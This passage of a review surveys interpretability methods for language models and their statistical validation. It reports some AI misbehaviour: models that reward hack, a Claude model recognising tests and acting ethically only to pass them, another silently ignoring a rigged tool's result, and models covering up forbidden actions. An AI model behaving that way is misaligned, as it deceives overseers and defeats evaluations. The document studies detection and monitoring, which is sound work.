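In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

One associational question is whether activations differ between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. If a classifier can predict refusal from one layer's activations, that layer contains information about refusal. But the layer may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both this layer and the answer.

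To answer an interventional question, the researcher changes the activations and measures whether the model refuses more or less often. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher knows that this intervention works on these prompts. The model may still have other mechanisms that produce refusals, and the intervention may fail on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's safety training).

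A counterfactual question concerns a single run. For example, after a model complies with a harmful request, a researcher might ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse that request. The answer holds for that run, and extends to other inputs only if the researcher also has a model of the structure behind it.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone with the weights can change an activation and rerun a prompt, but to find out what the model would have done if it had classified the request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations encode that classification. In an interchange test, the researcher takes the replacement activations from a run on a source input and compares the resulting output with the one the high-level model predicts, so each pair of inputs checks one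 counterfactual prediction.

| Method | The researcher starts with | What happens to the network | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A concept and labelled inputs | Nothing | Accuracy at each place | The information is present here |
| Attribution | An output | Usually nothing beyond computing gradients | A score for each part | This part contributes about this much |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations | Nothing | Features that still need names | These directions describe the activations compactly |
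| Attribution graph | One prompt and its answer | A replacement model stands in for it | A graph of features | These features probably led to this answer |
| Steering | A direction | The researcher adds the direction to its activations | Changed behaviour | Pushing activations this way changes behaviour |
| Text readout | One activation | Nothing | Words or a description | The activation may encode this |
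| Causal abstraction | An algorithm | The researcher swaps activations between inputs | Interchange intervention accuracy | The algorithm predicts the effects of these swaps |

The table describes each method by itself, but researchers can combine them with interventions. Intervening on an autoencoder feature or a probe direction supports a stronger claim than finding it does.

### Probes find information that the network may not use

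To train a probe, a researcher labels some inputs, runs the network on them normally, records the activations at one location, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain information about the labels.

Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which probe results are misleading. It adds three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe finds i + j in the first unit and k in the third with perfect accuracy, as we would expect if the network added i and j first and then added k. But neither unit affects the output. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the first unit's value from the source run into the base run changes it from 3 to 9, and the output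 stays at 6. If the network used the partial sum, the output would be 9 + 3 = 12.

This may also be why, in the BERT experiments on logical inference, probes found the relation between two noun phrases nearly everywhere while swaps singled out only a few places. Another possible reason is that a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. To allow for this, Geiger and colleagues trained control probes on random labels, with the same phrases always getting the same label. A control probe can succeed only by memorising these labels, so they subtracted its accuracy from the original probe's score.

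The correction made no real difference for noun phrases, because there were far too many phrase pairs to memorise. For quantifiers and negation, there were so few pairs that the control probes memorised them all, and the corrected scores fell to nearly zero. The size of the correction therefore depended on how many different phrases the dataset contained, and neither result showed which information the later layers used.

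Association is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring, where a probe only has to predict misbehaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its grading instead of doing the task. These probes need little enough compute to run in real time on large numbers of outputs. However, further training could remove the signal a probe detects without removing the behaviour, which is more likely if the behaviour never depended on that signal.

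### One importance score cannot identify a variable

Attribution methods measure how much each part of a network contributed to a particular output. Unlike probes, they do measure something causal. Integrated gradients, which researchers also use to find circuits, gives a part with value x the score

(x − b) × (average gradient between b and x),

where b is a baseline value, often zero.

Geiger and colleagues use a network that adds four numbers to show what this leaves out. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of the last two, and the output is their sum. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units are 7 and the output is 14. The output rises one-for-one with each unit, so the gradient is always 1 and both units get a score of 7.

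These scores are correct, since each unit supplies half of the total, but they are the same for two units that represent different things. An interchange intervention distinguishes the two. If the source is (1, 1, 5, 2), copying the first unit changes the output to 2 + 7 = 9, while copying the second leaves it at 14. Geiger and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in integrated gradients. A single number can express how much a part matters for an output, but not which inputs it combines or how later parts use the result.

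Attribution is still useful for deciding where to look. In BERT, the places where swaps succeeded also had large attributions. When two sentences differed in only one word, the vectors above that word usually had larger attributions than those above other words, as expected if that word decides the answer.

### Sparse autoencoders learn features first and name them later

With DAS, the researcher chooses a variable and searches for the subspace that holds it. A sparse autoencoder learns features without the researcher specifying which concepts to find. It reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, one for each active feature, and training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Afterwards, a person or a language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

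The feature and its name each need evidence. Low reconstruction error shows that a dictionary of features describes the activations well, but another dictionary might describe them equally well. The usual test of a name is whether it predicts when the feature will be active on new text. This test again measures association, and Joshi and colleagues cite work that found high scores even for random structure. The data also limit which features the method can separate. If sentiment and topic always change together, the activations alone can't show which one a feature represents.

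A list of features doesn't explain how they produce one another. Tracing a feature backwards through an MLP is difficult because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, and each neuron has its own non-linearity. The resulting circuit is either far too large to read or mixes general behaviour with what happens on one input. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features in between. If transcoders take the place of all the MLPs, the result is a replacement model that researchers can trace for one prompt at a time:

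1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns and the errors that the transcoders make.
2. Run the replacement model with the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and the errors added back in. On this prompt, it now gives exactly the original output.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each feature on each later feature, which is now just its activity times a fixed weight. A feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the later feature's input.
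4. Start at the answer and work backwards, keeping the largest contributions. The result is an attribution graph.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or strengthen some of the features, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The first four steps describe the replacement model, so the last one is essential. The replacement model agrees with the original on this prompt because of the added errors, which nobody has explained, and the two models could still reach the answer in different ways.

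An attribution graph can reveal a mechanism without researchers having to suspect it first. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the attribution graph, features for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the question, and they influenced the final answer more than an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The model had apparently worked out the answer in advance and then used its own result. The graph covers only one prompt, so it does not show when Claude ignores tools in general.

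Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, objects to studying a second network at all. Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, superposition, is that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata instead blames weak tools and ordinary faults in the architecture. He found that with later architectural improvements, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He and others had previously found almost none that were.

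If this holds for language models too, researchers could use single neurons as candidate variables and would not need to learn new directions. Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis. Being able to name a neuron also doesn't prove that the network uses it as its name suggests, so there is the same reason to test neurons with interventions as there is for autoencoder features.

### Steering can work along a direction the network never uses

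Researchers steer a model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, often the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts. Because steering is an intervention, it can show that changing the activations along a direction affects the model's output, which a probe alone cannot. But successful steering does not show that the network normally uses that direction.

Suppose a network outputs u + v, where u holds the answer and v is zero on every input. Adding 3 to v always raises the output by 3, so v is a perfect steering direction. But v plays no part in how the network computes its answers, because it never varies. An interchange intervention on v has no effect, since it only replaces a zero from one run with a zero from another.

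Joshi and colleagues cite cases of the opposite, in which a probe detects a concept accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

Steering is nevertheless among the most useful tools for safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the misbehaviour rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

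The 0% was therefore a poor estimate of how the model would behave if it did not recognise a test. But the experiment does not show how the model recognises tests, or how that recognition changes its behaviour. Some of the 8% could also come from disturbing the model in general, which researchers can check by adding random vectors of the same size.

### Turning activations into text

Feature names are short, and someone has to write them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead train a language model to describe activations in sentences. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

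At first, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both parts on these lists. The reconstructions then accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses may have introduced biases, because they taught the verbaliser to write plausible descriptions before it had learned to write accurate ones.

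Training does not directly reward true statements, so the descriptions need separate checks. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the two parts did not develop a private code. However, many descriptions are false. Some quote sentences that do not appear in the text, or name a particular king when the passage only mentions his dynasty. Claims about general themes are true more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true than one that appears once. The rate of false claims did not fall during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

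Editing the text description of an activation makes it possible to test whether the described content affects the model's output. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymes with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the line mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Replacing the activation outright with the one from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The description of Opus 4.6's activation may well be right about the rabbit, but that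 activation is probably not the only place, or not the main place, where the model stores its plan.

Steering towards "mouse" might also just make the word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. They then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit mentions no odd number, so the description seems to capture something that influences the choice. But Claude's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the experiment did not replicate on the public version of the model.

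The descriptions are most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model began its answer, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought of that hypothesis beforehand.

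The method requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens. They also say the method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements.

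A cheaper alternative gives a list of words instead of sentences. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another study from Anthropic, introduces the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from how a small change in an activation h would change the model's final-layer vectors at the same position and later ones. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, these effects form a matrix J for each layer. The readout is

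lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W converts the final vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

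The lens has one direction for each word, so researchers can also intervene by exchanging how strongly an activation points towards two words, leaving everything else in it unchanged. This resembles a DAS swap, except that the directions come from average effects rather than from training on a hypothesis, and both values come from the same run. The lens only covers concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

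### Full explanation or practical tools

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their Google DeepMind team had given up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering in favour of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and develop complicated methods only if simple ones, such as prompting, steering and probes, fail.

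Their main example is their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but in hindsight they could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on autoencoder features would generalise better to new kinds of data. That prediction was mostly false. They still found autoencoders useful for discovering unexpected concepts, and they do not claim that ambitious research should stop.

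Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that investigators need to know what led models to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating activations into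 text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

In a comment on the DeepMind post, one critic argued that asking how research will be useful within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the critic said, could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Cammarata draws the opposite conclusion from the same history, and thinks the prospects for understanding networks directly are far better than he had feared.

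Joshi and colleagues take a position between these. They accept that success on a practical task is valuable, but argue that researchers need causal reasoning to predict when it will carry over to new conditions. In the Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, the steering vector was useful on Anthropic's existing tests, but without an account of how the model recognises a test, nobody can tell whether the same vector will work on the next model or on a more realistic test.

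Causal abstraction can be useful whether researchers want a full explanation of a network or a practical tool, because the high-level model can cover a single behaviour. The bigger obstacle is that researchers need an algorithm to test, and the other methods can help them find one.

### Using the tools together

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading their descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing these with more resource-intensive methods. In the rigged-tool case, the description first suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and the attribution graph then supported this. An interchange test could go further and establish the rule the model follows.

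The graph already contains candidate variables, including the last two digits of the answer Claude worked out itself and the last two digits of the tool's result. In the simplest high-level model, Claude reports its own answer and ignores the tool. To test this, a researcher could use the original prompt as the base, with a correct answer of 491 and a tool result of 492. The source could be a problem whose answer is 356, with a tool result of 358.

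| What the researcher copies from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Last two digits of the model's own answer | 456 |
| Last two digits of the tool's result | 491 |
| Both | 456 |

The first prediction is 456 rather than 356 because the features encode only the ending, and the first digit should still come from the base. The researcher could make the swap by copying the features or by using DAS to learn a subspace for the same variable. DAS may be better, since Mueller and colleagues found in MIB that autoencoder features did no better than a network's ordinary neurons, while DAS did best.

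The test could also show that the rule is wrong. Claude may keep its own answer only when the tool's result is close to it, as 492 is to 491. After the first swap, Claude's own result is 456 and the tool's is 492, so Claude might report 492 instead. The researcher would then add a variable for the size of the gap and test it on new pairs of prompts.

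## Which scores show that an explanation is right, and how certain are they?

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) does not prove that an explanation is right, and nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network to check it against. Researchers therefore test the scores on systems they understand, where a useful score should be better for the correct explanation than for a broken one. Each score is estimated from a sample of tests, so it needs a margin of error.

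### Systems with a known explanation

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct high-level model by construction, but compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench is a collection of networks that Gupta and colleagues trained to carry out circuits written beforehand. These networks are closer to ordinary ones, although their tasks are simple because people had to design the circuits by hand.

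Simulated physical and electronic systems can also serve as tests. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) note in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a fully observable microprocessor and failed to recover its meaningful high-level properties. Méloux and colleagues paired each of ten systems with an accepted explanation. For example, simulated gas particles should obey a gas law, and a population of individual predators and prey should follow the Lotka–Volterra equations. The other systems are heat flow in one and two dimensions, a magnetic material, a network of genes, a logic circuit, a transistor circuit, the 6502 processor simulated transistor by transistor, and a Tracr transformer that ranks the numbers in a list.

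They wrote each alignment by hand. They then introduced errors into the explanations, for instance by changing a rule in the high-level model or the alignment, and checked which of more than thirty scores detected the errors. Some scores compare outputs on ordinary inputs, and others compare how outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic and representational scores, such as probe accuracy, measure what information the internal states contain. Causal scores compare the effects of interventions.

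Only causal scores reliably separated correct explanations from broken ones. Several other scores assigned large errors to correct explanations or missed many broken ones. This result follows partly from the design, because some broken explanations give exactly the right outputs on ordinary inputs, and comparing those outputs cannot detect them. The differences among the causal scores are more informative than this result.

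### Six planted faults

Méloux and colleagues also built six small systems, each with one deliberate fault in the explanation. They scored the correct and faulty versions 100 times each and tested whether the scores differed. Their own score, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), has two versions, only one of which disturbs the parts an explanation leaves out.

| Fault in the explanation | IIA | CAE, omitted parts left alone | CAE, omitted parts disturbed |
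|---|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It omits two variables that can switch on the output (the XOR leak) | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| It gives an intermediate variable the wrong value, and a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It says the output depends on an intermediate variable that has no effect | Caught | Caught | Caught |
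| It has the wrong threshold, but only for a value the system never reaches | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| It ignores an intermediate variable on which the output depends | Missed | Caught | Caught |

IIA caught only two of the six, but some of its misses are less serious than others. In the wrong-intermediate-value case, the system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and outputs ⅔m + 3. If x is 2 in the source, copying m gives an output of 7 in both models. IIA doesn't depend on how activations encode a value, so it treats the two versions of m as the same variable in different units. Researchers usually want this for neural networks, since they don't know the units in advance.

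The last row is puzzling because an ordinary interchange test on m should detect the fault. The system computes m = 2x + 1 and outputs 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation computes the output directly from x as 3x + 2. With x = 1 as the base and x = 2 as the source, copying m makes the system output 8, but the explanation still predicts 5. The test should also miss the wrong threshold, because it copies only values that the system produces without intervention. Méloux and colleagues seem to have implemented IIA differently from the usual definition. Under the usual definition, IIA would still detect two of the six faults, but not the same two.

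### How the Causal Abstraction Error works

To compute CAE, a researcher needs to know which low-level states correspond to each value of a high-level variable. One version of the test runs as follows:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and a value for each from its full range.
2. Choose a low-level state that corresponds to those values.
3. In some of the tests, also overwrite the omitted parts with random values.
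4. Run both models, translate the low-level result into high-level values, and measure how far apart the two results are.

CAE is the average distance over many such tests:

CAE = average of D( Run(Hⱼ), τ(Run(Lᵢ)) ),

where j is the high-level intervention, i is the matching low-level one, τ translates states as before, and D measures the distance between the variables being compared. Disturbing the omitted parts has no counterpart in the high-level model, so any effect on the result counts as an error.

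In the XOR leak, the explanation is that X determines M, M determines Y, and two further variables, a and b, do nothing. All values are 0 or 1. The faulty system actually computes

y = m OR (a XOR b),

where a XOR b is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. In ordinary runs a and b are both 0, so y always equals m. If the base has x = 0 and the source has x = 1, copying m changes the output to 1, as predicted. The other three combinations of base and source also give the predicted output, so IIA is 100%.

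Suppose that a CAE test sets M to 0 and gives a and b random values:

| m | a | b | a XOR b | Output of the system | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Half of these tests expose the fault. If M is 1, the output is 1 whatever a and b are, so a quarter of all tests with disturbed variables fail. A researcher who always changed a and b together would not find the fault.

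Causal scrubbing would also miss this leak, because a and b are 0 on every input it could copy from. Whether the leak makes the explanation wrong depends on what the explanation is for. The explanation correctly predicts everything the system does in ordinary runs, but it would fail if damage, further training or a new kind of input changed a or b.

The evidence for disturbing omitted parts comes from only two of the ten systems. In the other eight, the explanation leaves nothing out, so the two versions of CAE are the same test. In the wrong-threshold case, the disturbance sometimes pushed the system into states it never normally enters, which raised the error of the correct explanation and made the fault harder to detect.

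CAE would also be difficult to compute for a language model. DAS finds a subspace for a variable, but not the full set of activations that represent each value. A researcher could collect activations from inputs on which the variable has the desired value, but that is again close to an interchange intervention. Because CAE scores an explanation under a given alignment, it also cannot rule out that the alignment was contrived to make the explanation pass.

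### Rare errors need many tests

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the correct explanation from the broken one. Explanations that are rarely wrong take more tests to expose. If an explanation fails on a fraction p of tests, the chance that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so finding an error that affects 1% of inputs with 95% probability takes about 300 tests.

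Méloux and colleagues checked this with Tracr transformers that rank the numbers in a list. Their faulty explanation made one mistake, which was to give the first number the highest rank instead of the lowest when it was the smallest. This happens in a tenth of random lists of ten different numbers. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of tests required was about 2.5 times the length of the list. The size of the transformer affected the number of tests only through the length of the list.

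By the same calculation, an explanation that passes 300 tests out of 300 could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. This limit applies only to the kind of inputs tested. If an explanation fails only on long prompts, testing it on a million short ones will not reveal the failure.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

On ordinary language models, researchers can at least compare methods under identical conditions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) from Mueller and colleagues fixes the tasks, models and pairs of inputs for this purpose. Researchers upload their results to public leaderboards, and the final scores come from test data they cannot see.

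One track scores circuit-finding methods by their recovery at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. The area under the recovery curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and the area between the curve and the line at 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD). Recovery of 1.3 at every size would give a good CPR of 1.3 but a poor CMD of 0.3, because the circuits would score higher than the model they should describe.

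In the style of InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to do the name task using a known circuit. This let them check whether each method ranked that circuit's connections highest. The score is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one outside it.

| Method | Known circuit: score for ranking (higher is better) | Name task in GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) |
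|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted-prompt activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection gave the best CMD for GPT-2, but in a different network with a known circuit, it ranked the circuit's connections worse than chance. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ and Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for this slow method. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good CMD as proof that a method has found the right connections. Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark.

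The other track is for methods that find a high-level variable, and it uses IIA for most tasks. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that learn which existing units to swap, either neurons or sparse autoencoder features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives the following scores for Llama-3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers. The last two rows are later submissions.

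| Method | Letter of the right answer | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 | A city's continent | A city's country | A city's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 77 | 54 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Selected neurons | 86 | 66 | 47 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 80 | 58 | 38 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Whole vector | 77 | 46 | 35 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | – | – | 53 | 84 | 70 | 72 |
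| DAS with an extra network in training | 95 | 81 | – | 83 | 70 | 72 |

Autoencoder features scored below plain neurons for all six variables. Comparing the features with neurons is fairer than comparing them with DAS, which trains on the variable itself. With both features and neurons, the researcher only selects from existing units. The result is good evidence against using these autoencoders to locate a known variable, but it does not measure how well they reveal concepts nobody had thought of.

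The non-linear submissions improved most on the facts about cities. However, a sufficiently flexible method can compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, and the competition's organisers ask for more controls before anyone accepts these gains as better explanations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead learns its units from the local geometry of the activations, without knowing the variable. It beat DAS on continents, and in Llama it came within two points of DAS on the rest. These scores come from MIB's validation data, not the hidden test set.

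Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the importance scores from several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2, while patching each connection reached 2.30. A CPR so far above 1 also means the circuits describe GPT-2's own behaviour poorly. No submission had the best result on every task for both scores.

### Averages and effect sizes that mislead

Average IIA can be high even when a method has completely failed to find the variable, if many of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Chang and colleagues therefore score those swaps separately from the ones that should change the answer. A method that finds nothing then scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second.

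Some studies report how strongly a swap changes the output instead of how often it gives the right answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, the score for a subspace found with DAS is typically two to three times the score for the whole vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. When a vector is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole vector. So if one part has three times the effect of the whole vector, the rest must have about minus two times the effect of the whole vector.

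In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, and swapping a single direction learned with DAS moved its answer three times as far as swapping the whole final vector. The usual DAS training loss rewards larger effects, so it favours directions that exaggerate the effect in this way. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole vector instead removed most of the excess. Reports of effect sizes should therefore include the effect of swapping the whole vector at the same place.

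IIA measures only whether the answer is right, so it does not show this excess when swapping the whole vector already gives the predicted answer.

### How large is the sampling error?

Benchmark scores usually come without a margin of error. Muratore and Mathis trained their method three times at one site for MIB's multiple-choice task, and the scores varied by 0.9 points either way. This variation shows how much the result depends on the random start of training, but not how much it would change with different test questions. A single test pair was worth 0.8 points, so there were only about 125 pairs. At 80% accuracy, the usual 95% margin for that sample size is about seven points either way, so a lead of three or four points at one site could easily be luck.

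Asiaee proposes Certified Interventional Fidelity, a statistical procedure for putting reliable margins of error on such scores. The researcher first has to state which measure of success, between 0 and 1, is being averaged, and over which inputs and interventions. Without this information, the score has no definite meaning.

Asiaee illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits and smaller versions made by removing part of one hidden layer. Each smaller version serves as the high-level model, and the test swaps matching neurons in both networks. One version agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement at different swap rates.

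If the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand, the standard Hoeffding bound gives the number needed for a margin of ε with an error probability of δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.02 and 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so the number of tests required is 3.689 / 0.0008, or about 4,600. A margin of 0.01 requires four times as many, about 18,400.

This guarantee fails if the researcher watches the results arrive and stops when they look good. Each look is another opportunity for luck to push the score over the threshold. One remedy divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points and gives the nth test a share of

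δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These shares add up to δ however long the experiment lasts, so the intervals stay valid whenever the researcher stops. But the intervals are wide. After 4,600 tests, the margin is 4.8 percentage points instead of 2.

Asiaee gets much narrower intervals by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. To test whether the true failure rate could be 10%, a hypothetical gambler bets against it. If the rate is 10%, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. A researcher who sees the stake grow that much can therefore reject the 10% rate, even after checking the stake after every test. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each successful test multiplies the stake by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row multiply it by just over 20. In the experiments, it took 64 tests to show that an exact copy of the digit network had a fidelity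 above 90%, compared with 889 using the wider intervals.

The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and reweight the results so that they still describe the original population. In the digit experiments, this needed more tests than random sampling. To confirm a fidelity just above 90%, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, while a sampler that learned from past failures needed 3,800. Random sampling also had a slightly lower median for showing that a poor explanation was poor.

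### Certified scores for the GPT-2 name circuit

Asiaee applied the procedure to GPT-2 small on the name task. The tests copied clean activations of 3 to 13 heads into runs on corrupted prompts and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Restoring all 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95%. The wider intervals needed 1,875 tests to establish 90% and did not establish 95% within 2,000.

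However, restoring only the three name mover heads recovered 96.4%, and 110 tests were enough to establish 90%. Like the late neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, these heads already carry what earlier heads contributed, so an account that leaves out how GPT-2 detects the repeated name would still score highly. The narrow interval therefore means that the estimate of average recovery is precise, but it doesn't make the 13-head circuit a better explanation. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score precisely from knowing that it measures the right thing.

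### Resampling and the choice of ablation

A margin of error around one circuit's score also doesn't account for the chance that slightly different data would have produced a different circuit. To measure this, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole circuit search on each. They compared circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in at least one of the two. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 60 would score 60/140, or 0.43.

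The circuits that gradient-based methods found in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B were highly unstable under nearly every change tested, including resampling, paraphrased prompts, different corruptions and different search settings. Approximation errors are not the only cause, because the effect of each connection in GPT-2 still varied greatly from one name prompt to the next when measured exactly, without gradients. A connection's average importance can therefore depend on which prompts are in the dataset, and a strict cut-off turns small changes in that average into different circuits.

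Resampling can also improve the search. In the circuit competition, one team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between resampled datasets. This and two other changes to how the team selected connections gave some of the best CMD scores on the name task. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the same approach scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

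The type of ablation can matter even more. In the MIB results for GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it estimated the effect of inserting activations from a corrupted prompt, and 0.28 when it used average activations. To score a circuit, MIB replaces everything outside it with corrupted-prompt activations, which favours circuits found in the same way. On the known circuit, average activations did slightly better. The score of the 26-head name circuit also depended heavily on the ablation. More test prompts cannot remove such differences, because the score measures a different quantity under each type of ablation.

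### What a sound report states

A reader can judge a score only if the report states:

- which inputs and interventions the researchers sampled, including the type of ablation and how they chose the source inputs;
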